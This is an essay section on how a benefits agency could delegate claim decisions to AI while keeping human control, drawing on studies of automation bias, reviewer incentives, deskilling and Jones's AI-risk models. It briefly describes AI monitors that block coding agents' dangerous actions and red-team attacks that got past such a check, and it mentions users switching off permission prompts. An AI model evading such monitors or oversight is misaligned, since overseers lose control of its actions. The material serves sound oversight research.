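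## Looking for ways to delegate that keep more human control

The agency has to pay to keep officers who can correct the system's mistakes. If that costs as much as deciding every claim by hand, the benefit of delegating can't be separated from the loss of control, and AI has no counterpart to clean energy. If it costs much less, the agency can keep most of the saving and lose less control.

The agency has four obvious options. The AI could advise while officers go on deciding, or it could decide while officers review its decisions. Officers could keep deciding some claims themselves to stay in practice. The agency could also use other AI systems to help people oversee the one that decides.

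### AI that advises but does not act

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called AI that only advises people "tool AI". It works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route that the driver is free to ignore. An "agent AI" would drive the car itself. Karnofsky argued that people who worried about powerful AI had mostly imagined agents, and that tools would be safer and closer to what software companies already built.

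Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that drivers can judge a route because they know what a good one looks like. He argued that nobody can vet a plan too complicated to understand, so following it is little safer than letting the AI carry it out. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen added an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An AI that waits for a human at every step is slower than one that doesn't, so firms that insist on tools will lose business to firms that use agents. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run is a kind of action that improves an AI's answers.

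Programmers' behaviour partly supports Branwen. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask for permission before each command or act without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data from early 2026, in which new users let the tool run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. By August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and that 62 percent of users had at some point used that setting or told the tool to stop asking about system commands. Business customers who adopted automatic approval produced about 25 percent more code changes, though they chose the setting themselves and may have been busier anyway. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more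 often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching and intervening.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of tool in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is. Without goals, the system should have no incentive to slant its answers, so people could use it to check plans they can't fully follow themselves. It could also estimate the chance that an agent's next step will cause harm and block the step if the chance is too high. Branwen's economic objection still applies, however. People would have to make the decisions themselves, and anyone in a hurry could connect the system's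 answers to a program that carries them out.

Even so, advice saves some work. The best evidence for an office like the claims agency comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where companies that buy up old debts sue the debtors. Only 6 percent of defendants in debt cases respond, and when they don't, the court can rule for the company by default. Court staff check up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year against more than a dozen legal requirements, spending about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 requests that the court had granted. The company should have lost outright in 4 percent and been awarded less in 10 percent, and 32 percent contained errors that it should have had to correct before winning.

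Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends an answer and highlights the passage in the file that supports it. The court still makes the decision. They tested the assistant on 66 law students, who had more time than court staff do. Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. On requirements that meant searching through many documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62 percent.

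The audit also shows that human control can be weak even before any work is delegated to AI. An official who has four minutes for a file of about 55 pages has formal authority over the case but knows little about it, so giving that official a good AI assistant may increase human control.

Suppose the claims agency has 100 officers who each cost $50,000 and decide 1,000 claims a year, and that the AI system costs almost nothing to run. If the result held there, officers would take 25.9 percent less time per claim, and the agency would need only 74 of them. It would save about $1.3 million a year, compared with $5 million if it handed every claim to the AI. That is about a quarter of the benefit, with a person still deciding every claim.

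### When the adviser has already chosen

That last clause may be true only formally, because a system that frames the choice can gain real authority without anyone delegating a decision to it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter reading an AI's shortlist, a credit officer looking at an AI's risk score and a procurement director looking at an AI's ranked list of suppliers. Each of them approves the outcome, but disagreeing with the system means extra work close to a deadline.

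At the claims agency, an adviser might summarise a 40-page file in half a page, recommend a refusal and draft the letter. If the summary leaves out a doctor's note, an officer who reads only the summary won't know the note exists, so the officer's signature is approval in name only.

Experiments show that AI suggestions can strongly influence doctors' judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Accuracy fell even among the more experienced radiologists, though by less.

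Showing people the evidence behind an AI's advice does not reliably help them judge it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with advice from a large language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong accepted a correct answer 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without one. But physicians who had been right resisted an incorrect answer only 35 percent of the time with such a citation, compared with 92 percent without one.

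Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier research suggested that checkable evidence reduces blind reliance. The two results may be compatible. A highlighted line in a court file can settle whether the file contains a signed declaration, whereas a medical article can support a general statement that doesn't apply to the patient. If so, citations protect real authority only where the cited passage answers the question by itself. A cited passage can settle many of the questions in a benefit claim, such as whether an applicant's income is below a limit, but not whether the applicant is fit for work.

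People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. An officer who disregards the adviser keeps full control but loses the benefit of the advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice to judges, cites one laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, people with advice predicted better than people without it but significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

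One remedy for nominal approval is to have officers reach a view before they see the AI's. They are then less likely to anchor on its answer, but they have to read the whole file, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. The agency could save time without the risk of anchoring only on the parts of the job that don't require judgement, such as finding the right page of a file. An officer who lets a machine do that gives up little control, provided the machine doesn't miss pages.

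### Reviewing what the AI has decided

With review, the AI decides every claim and an officer checks each decision before the agency sends it out. Reviewing all 100,000 claims at $20 each would take about 40 officers and cost $2 million, leaving $3 million of the $5 million saving. For 20,000 of the claims, the review costs more than the delegation saves, so the agency would save $3.2 million if it left those claims to its officers.

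Whether those officers would improve the decisions depends largely on how good the AI is. The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises. On average, people working with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. Measured against that better performer, the combination gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

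This is a problem for using human review as a safeguard. An agency mostly delegates when the AI is at least as good as its officers, and in those cases the officers are likely to make the results worse by overturning correct decisions more often than they fix wrong ones. AI has also improved a great deal since those experiments, so human review will now make results worse on more tasks.

Newer trials with doctors fit the pattern but are not quite as discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a trial reported in 2026, Everett and colleagues tested an AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly beat the AI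 alone.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines which cases a person should see. In its fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. This suggests that the claims agency's $2 million would do more good if it paid for officers to decide the doubtful claims properly than if it paid for them to review every claim.

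Anthropic recently tested routine approval with 1,053 paid professional testers by replacing one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6 percent of the time overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Suppose the claims agency's system wrongly decides 5,000 claims a year and its reviewers are as alert as those testers. The reviewers would catch 680 of the mistakes, at a cost of about $2,900 each. If they caught every mistake, the cost would be $400 each. Benefit officers might do much better than the testers, who were working on somebody else's project in an artificial environment, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that constant approvals don't work. The fall in attention during a session is stronger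 evidence because it appeared within one study, under the same conditions.

Human review may have a purpose other than accuracy. A claimant may want a human to be answerable for a refusal even if the human makes slightly more mistakes than the machine, and officers who can overrule a system keep a kind of control that a statistical comparison doesn't measure. These are fair reasons for human review when reviewers read the claims, but a reviewer who approves everything the system decides neither corrects its mistakes nor knows enough to answer for them.

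What the agency asks people to approve may matter as much as how often it asks. Claude Code users approve almost every request to run a single command, but they reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents. The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they judge plans better, but it suggests that people engage when a question is large enough to have an opinion about. The agency's officers might exercise more control by examining one proposed change in how the system treats self-employed applicants than by clicking through 8,000 decisions about them.

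Control also depends on when people intervene. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of AI agents into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering. Auditing comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore recommends stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. It also distinguishes tasks whose results people can check easily from tasks that need either trust or laborious oversight. The agency can reverse most refusals later and pay the arrears, so it could let the system's decisions take effect and review a selection afterwards, except when a claimant would lose their home in the meantime.

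### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

Better training and shorter shifts might keep reviewers alert, but reviewers also have less incentive to read carefully as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* outlines their argument. If an AI is almost always right, a reviewer who approves everything is almost always right too. Careful reading takes effort and rarely changes the result, so an employer has to pay reviewers more and more to do it.

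Paying reviewers to check the AI's decisions carefully gets more expensive as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that reading a claim carefully, instead of clicking "approve", costs a reviewer effort worth $5, and that careful reading catches every mistake. The agency can't see who reads carefully, so it pays a bonus for each final decision that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of claims, careful reading raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of claims, the bonus must be at least $500, and at 0.1 percent it must be at least $5,000. Because nearly every final decision is right, the agency pays the bonus on nearly every claim, even though delegating a claim saves only $50 on average.

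Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong and *q*(*e*) the chance that a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches the mistake. The final decision is then wrong with probability

*p* × (1 − *q*(*e*))

If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct decisions, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort. Cleverer rules, such as bonuses for a whole batch of correct decisions, may slow the increase as *p* falls, but pay must still grow without limit as *p* approaches zero if it depends only on whether the final answers are right.

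An employer in this position may give up on review. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the firms Bastani and Cachon describe may rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people attentive. Some experimental evidence supports the last option. In a 2022 study of recruiters, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, those who worked with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those who worked with a deliberately imperfect one.

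Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant mistakes in a small share of tasks, ρ, for which it already knows the right answer, and pay a bonus, *b*, for each planted mistake that a reviewer corrects. In the simplest version of their model, a reviewer who is indifferent to risk makes an effort equal to ρ*b*. This formula doesn't include the AI's own error rate, so the employer no longer has to pay more for vigilance as the AI improves. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

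The agency could plant mistakes in 5 percent of the claims and pay reviewers $100 for each one they find. A reviewer who read carefully would then earn an average bonus of $5 a claim, just enough to make the effort worthwhile, however reliable the system became. The bonuses would cost $500,000 a year, leaving $2.5 million of the saving before the cost of preparing the planted cases. Because the agency would know the right answers, it could correct any planted mistakes that reviewers missed before they reached claimants.

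The method works only if reviewers can't tell the planted mistakes from the others. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real errors that people have already corrected, which look natural but become scarcer as the AI improves. The model also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many officers would read carefully out of concern for claimants, so keeping them vigilant would cost less than the formula implies. But caring about the work doesn't prevent fatigue or help a reviewer who no longer knows how to judge a claim.

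### Keeping people in practice

There is now experimental evidence on whether people lose skill when AI does their work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey during mathematics sessions that covered about 15 percent of the year's curriculum. One group practised with a plain chat version of GPT-4. Another used a tutor version, made with input from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials.

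During practice, the plain version raised students' grades by 48 percent and the tutor version raised them by 127 percent. When the researchers then took the AI away, students who had used the plain version scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. The tutor version largely avoided this loss. Both groups had access to the same model, so the harm came from how students used it and could largely be separated from the help.

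Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their most careful experiment, they gave 585 people fraction problems, let some consult GPT-5, and then removed the AI for the last three problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 71 percent of those three, against 77 percent in the control group. The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers, so part of this gap may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers, although the groups had scored about the same on an earlier test.

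Claims officers have practised their skill for years, so evidence from experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies fits them better than evidence from students and online volunteers, who are learning a skill or recalling one they seldom use. Many hospitals use AI that draws a box around possible growths on the doctor's screen. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and some in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the share of these unaided examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent before the introduction to 22.4 percent after.

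This observational study compared two periods and had no control group. The patients in the later months may have been healthier, or some other change at the centres may have lowered the rate. The result remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between the examinations, but that adjustment can't rule out causes that nobody recorded.

A newer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.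 This trial also had no separate control group. It lasted long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Several of the inexperienced doctors also performed few examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore have come from a habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear, which fades once doctors stop using the AI, rather than from a lasting loss of skill.

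The Polish result suggests that doing some work by hand may not be enough to preserve skill if people alternate between working with AI and without it. Those doctors performed 648 unaided examinations in the three months after the AI arrived, an average of 34 each, and still did worse at them than before. If the explanation from habit is right, practice should come in long unbroken periods. None of these studies compared regular practice with no practice, so nobody yet knows how much is needed.

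The claims agency could keep a random fifth of claims for its officers. This would reduce the saving by a fifth, to $4 million. Twenty officers could decide those 20,000 claims full-time without the AI, which would avoid the switching that may have hurt the Polish doctors. If the director later had to withdraw the system, 20 people could not decide 100,000 claims, but they could train the other 80 to decide claims well. The agency could instead rotate a larger group of officers through periods of unaided work, so that more officers kept some skill, though each would keep less.

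The claims that officers keep have to be chosen at random. Keeping the fifth of claims that save the least when delegated would cost only $200,000, an average of $10 each. But those claims also take an officer the least time, and officers who saw nothing else would soon be unable to judge a hard one.

The agency can also run the AI on a random sample of the claims officers decide, without acting on the results, and compare its answers with theirs. This needs far fewer than 20,000 claims. If the officers and the system disagree on about 5 percent of claims, a random sample of 2,000 would measure that rate to within about one percentage point, for about $100,000. The officers aren't always right, so somebody would have to look into the disagreements, but the director would at least know how many there were and what they were about.

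The agency should also test the officers. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular assessments with the AI switched off, and define the rate at which skill is drifting as

(unaided performance now − unaided performance before) ÷ time between the tests

If officers judged 95 percent of test files correctly last year and judge 92 percent correctly this year, their skill is falling by three percentage points a year. Di Santi and Florida tried this measure only in a simulation, so it is not yet known whether it can detect a real decline early. But it is cheap, and an agency that never tests its officers won't find out that they have lost their skill until it needs them.

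### Using AI to help people oversee AI

Reviewing every decision wastes officers' attention on those that are fine. Another AI system could pick out the 10,000 most doubtful decisions for officers to read. At $20 each, this review would cost $200,000 and leave $4.8 million of the saving.

Anthropic's replacement for constant approvals is a separate model that checks each action before the programming agent takes it and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The agent then usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Users therefore get fewer questions, and those questions are more likely to matter.

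In the experiment with dangerous commands, the check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from the check's 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. Among real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which method to use and another AI model graded the harm. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check. These succeeded 12 percent of the time at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the check.

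These figures show that an automatic check can prevent harm, but preventing harm doesn't by itself preserve human control. A user who never sees the blocked commands doesn't learn what the agent tends to attempt. If the checking system decides which claims officers read, no officer reads the rest, and their approval of those claims is again only nominal. Two systems that learned from similar data may also make the same mistakes, in which case the check will pass the decisions that most need human review. The agency could guard against both problems by having officers read a small random sample of unflagged claims and publishing how many were wrong.

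*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of ways to help people judge an AI system, and concludes that giving useful help is far from simple when people know the AI is usually but not always right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes redesigning the overseer's job as well as the machine. Developers would add deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help people catch up with what an agent has been doing. Employers would rotate staff before they tire, train them to notice fatigue and protect time for unaided work. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposal on decades of research into automation, going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They have not tested the whole package on people who oversee AI agents.

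AI might also help people act together, which none of the methods above attempts. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a language model drafted statements of common ground for groups of people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. In the agency's case, a claimants' association could use AI to compare thousands of refusal letters. The association might discover that the system regularly misreads one kind of payslip, a pattern no individual claimant could have seen, and bring a single complaint for everyone affected.

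Such tools would give people more voice but would not restore the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose, because even a better-organised complaint depends on somebody in authority choosing to listen. The agency could also use the same technology to answer complaints faster than people could write them.

### How far control separates from the saving

Here is what each method would do at the claims agency, on the assumption that all of the saving comes from officers' pay:

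| Method | Saving left | Officers still needed, out of 100 | Control it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide every claim with AI advice | $1.3 million | 74 | The decision itself, if officers still read the evidence |
| Officers review every AI decision | $3 million | 40 | The power to overrule, if reviewers pay attention |
| Officers decide a random fifth without AI | $4 million | 20 | Skill, and the ability to take the work back |
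| Officers review 10,000 decisions that another AI flags | $4.8 million | 4 | Attention to doubtful cases, if the flags are good |

The loss inherent in the handover, that officers no longer make the decisions, fits the inseparability claim. If officers keep a random fifth of the decisions, the agency loses a fifth of the saving. Having the machine only advise works slightly better, since officers keep all the decisions and the agency still gets a quarter of the saving. But this is only because the machine takes over some searching that was never the valuable part of the decision.

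The losses that are only side effects of the handover are much cheaper to reduce. For 2 percent of the saving, the agency can measure how often the system and its officers disagree. For 4 percent it can have a human review the most doubtful decisions, and for 20 percent it can keep a group of people who know how to do the job. If that group could rebuild the service within a few months, the agency would have handed over four fifths of its decisions but lost much less than four fifths of its ability to take them back. That would refute the strong form of the claim, though the evidence that practice preserves skill is still limited.

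The hardest loss to reduce is the decline in the state's need for its officials, which results from many handovers together. In the table, the number of officers the agency needs falls exactly in step with the money it saves, because the savings are their pay, and their leverage falls with their number. A law could weaken this link by voiding any refusal that lacks an officer's signature. Even 40 reviewers could then halt the agency by striking. But a government that no longer needed their judgement could repeal such a law far more easily than it could once have replaced 100 skilled people.

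The benefit of delegation can therefore be separated from the loss of control to a degree that depends on the kind of control. A typical American factory could halve its air pollution per unit by giving up about 1 percent of its output. The claims agency can get information about its system by giving up a similar share. It would have to give up ten or twenty times as much to keep its skills, and it can't keep making the decisions without losing most of what it hoped to gain.

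## Weighing the benefit of delegation against the loss of control

The agency can regain some kinds of control by adding safeguards, so it has to decide how much that control is worth. Where no safeguard helps, it can only decide how many claims to delegate. Cost-benefit analysis can in principle handle both decisions, even when a benefit and a harm always come together. A surgeon can't remove an appendix without cutting the patient, but can still compare the good of the operation with the harm of the wound.

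Suppose the loss of control over each delegated claim is worth $30 to the people it affects, and nothing can reduce it. The agency should then delegate the 70,000 claims that save more than $30 each. They save $65 on average, or $4.55 million in total, and the lost control costs $2.1 million, so the net gain is $2.45 million. Delegating every claim would produce a net gain of only $2 million. The agency can therefore work out how much to delegate even though the benefit and the loss are inseparable. But the answer depends on the $30, and nobody knows what the right figure is or whether it stays the same from the first claim to the last.

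### Growth and extinction from the same use of AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built two models of a much larger choice of this kind. In the first, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that economic growth and the risk of human extinction come from the same use of AI. People use a powerful AI for *T* years. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. They can't buy any protection, so they can choose only *T*, and they choose it to maximise

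exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀ × exp(*gT*))

The first part is the probability that humanity survives. The second is the welfare, *u*, that a survivor gets from consumption, which starts at *c*₀ and grows. Death counts as zero welfare.

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, people should continue while

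δ × *v* < *g*

Jones puts *v*, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and the yearly risk of death from it is 1 percent, the first year of use costs 6 percent of a year's consumption and brings 10 percent, so people should start. As they get richer, *v* rises, because further consumption adds less to their welfare and they would lose more by dying. They should stop when *v* reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

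How soon that happens depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion that also describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. *v* then rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and gaining the last 4 points takes a 55-fold increase. With γ = 2, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through, and *v* reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent. For a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best choices are these:

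| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss from the first year of use equals 12 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10 percent, so people should never start, whatever their γ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration and says that our uncertainty surely covers both. With log utility, people should use AI for 40 years at the lower risk and not at all at the higher one.

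The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Similarly, a claimant who has waited months for a payment may welcome a machine that decides the same day, while a well-paid official may object to it on principle.

In a richer version of the model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, people with a γ of 2 should accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent, and those with a γ of 3 at most 1.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent. But if AI brought 10 percent growth and also halved the ordinary death rate, the limits would rise to 29 and 26.5 percent. They would be so much higher because longer life is the same kind of good as the one at risk, and people don't tire of it as they do of more consumption.

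A loss of control may be easier to justify when people get some control back in return. For example, a claimant who gets a decision in a day can sign a lease or turn down a bad job. Money that the agency saves doesn't give claimants this kind of control unless somebody spends it on them.

### Paying for a lower risk

In the second model, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI and the income it brings as given. A disaster may happen once, about ten years from now, and people can spend money beforehand to make it less likely. If they spend *x*, the risk is

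(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and α measures how effective the money is.

American policymakers usually value a life at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1 percent. Money could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones finds this less outlandish in light of the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

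To allow for uncertainty, Jones solved the model for 10 million combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of cases and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. These results count only people alive now. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending in the main example from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

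These results depend on how much safety spending reduces the risk, which Jones assumed because nobody has measured it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people who work on reducing the risk accuse one another of increasing it. The commenter would be very worried if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on AI safety. In the formula, spending can be useless but never harmful. If some safety spending makes AI more dangerous, the case for spending at least 1 percent of GDP is weaker than the simulations suggest.

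### Choosing how much AI to use or how safe to make it

The two models have the same author and describe the same disaster, but only the second assumes that the harm can be separated from the use of AI. In the first, the risk per year of use is fixed and people choose how much to use AI, so the question is when to stop. In the second, the amount of AI is fixed and people choose how much risk comes with it, so the question is how much to pay to reduce that risk.

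The inseparability claim is only partly correct, so delegation does not belong entirely in the first model. Only the loss of the decision itself belongs there, and the losses that the agency can pay to reduce belong in the second. A regulator therefore has to make both choices together. Neither model combines them, though Jones acknowledges in the earlier paper that investment in safety might lower the risk and that it might be best to wait until the risk has fallen.

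When people make both choices together, safety research can increase the total risk they accept. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, people in the first model never use AI, so their total risk is zero. If safety research halved the yearly risk, people with log utility would use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. They would still be better off by their own standards.

The same thing can happen at the claims agency. If each delegated claim cost $80 in lost control, the agency should delegate only 20,000 claims, for a total loss of $1.6 million. If a free safeguard halved the loss per claim to $40, it should delegate 60,000 claims, and the total loss would rise to $2.4 million. The net gain would also rise, from $200,000 to $1.8 million, so the safeguard is worth having. But a regulator who wants to limit the total loss of control can't rely on safeguards alone.

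### Losing control is not the same as dying

The harm in both models is the death of everyone. But people who lose control to AI are still alive and might even be prosperous. They might lose only part of their control, and they might recover it.

A small change to the first model shows how much this matters. Suppose the disaster kills nobody but permanently takes away a share λ of everyone's welfare. People should then start using AI if

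δ × λ × *v* < *g*

With a yearly risk of 2 percent, a *v* of 6 and growth of 10 percent, they should refuse if λ is 1, as before. If λ is one half, the expected loss in the first year falls from 12 to 6 percent of a year's consumption, and they should start. They should refuse only if λ is above about 0.83.

Nobody knows the value of λ. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably set it high, because they expect the economy and the state to stop serving people once neither depends on them. Someone who expects AI systems to be faithful would set it close to zero. Jones could use a figure that governments already have for the value of a life, but they have no such figure for human control.

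### Trying to put a price on control

Economists can sometimes estimate how much people value something that has no market price, such as extra years of life, from what they give up for it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) did this for control.

In a laboratory game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to run a project, which means choosing between two versions of it and deciding how much effort to make. Each point of effort adds one percentage point to the chance of success, but effort costs money. The principal can hand the project to an agent, who usually prefers the other version. Before knowing what the agent will do, the principal states the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand over the project.

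In one of the ten games, a principal who makes an effort of 50 gets 195 points if the project succeeds and 75 if it fails, an average of 135. If the agent runs the project with an effort of 50, the principal gets 190 or 100, an average of 145, because the agent bears the cost of the effort. A principal who demands an effort of exactly 50 therefore treats 135 points with control as equal to 145 points without it.

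Risk aversion or concern for the other player might explain some of that gap. So in a second stage, Bartling and colleagues showed the principals the gambles that their choices had produced, without mentioning the project, and asked what guaranteed payment they would accept in place of each. If people cared only about the payoffs, they would have valued the two gambles from each game equally.

The 69 principals, most of them students in Zurich, valued the gambles that came from giving up control 16.7 percent more on average than those that came from keeping it. They had been willing to sacrifice that difference for control itself, and 83 percent of them sacrificed something. The value of control roughly doubled when the stakes doubled. The stakes were modest, since participants earned about $80 on average.

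*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan with 274 principals. The premium for keeping control ranged from 13 to 25 percent, depending on the country and the version of the game. People still paid to keep control in versions where a computer program made the agent's choices. The only motive that clearly explained the premium was a wish to carry out one's own decision, not power over another person or freedom from another person's decisions. However, the program picked its effort at random, so the experiment did not test how people feel about giving way to a capable AI.

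More recent experiments have used better machines. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), people made hiring decisions and forecasts that they could delegate to an AI or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Their reluctance may therefore have come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, most people who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that would negotiate for them said they wanted to keep full control. Another kind of help served participants better than the kind they preferred.

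The taste for control seems to be real, and it appears in several countries and tasks. But this doesn't justify adding 16.7 percent to the value of every claim that the agency's officers decide, because the experiments measured one person's control over their own project. At the agency, the officers and the director have that kind of control, but claimants never had it.

An official's enjoyment of power over claimants may also be a bad reason to leave the decision with the official. Bartling and colleagues cite Adam Smith's view that a democracy of slaveholders would never abolish slavery, because the slaveholders loved to dominate. Their pleasure in control was real, but it should not have counted against abolition.

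The experiments also leave out most of what makes collective control valuable. Bartling and colleagues subtracted whatever people gained from being able to secure a better outcome. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing that gain, because they think people who can strike, vote and refuse to cooperate get better treatment. A citizen also can't buy more collective control alone. If one person paid to keep skilled officers at the agency, everyone else would benefit just as much, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Finally, delegating didn't make the students in Zurich lose the ability to run a project, or make it harder for the next student to run one.

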